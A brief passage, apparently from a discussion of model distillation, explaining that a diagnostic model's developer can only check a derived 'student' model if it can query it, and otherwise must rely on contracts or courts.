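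A provider also needs to be able to query the student. If the hospital's software team used its student only on the hospital's own computers, the diagnostic model's developer would probably never get to test it. A competitor that sells access to its student is easier to check, but by then it has already trained the student, and the developer has to rely on a contract or a court for any remedy.
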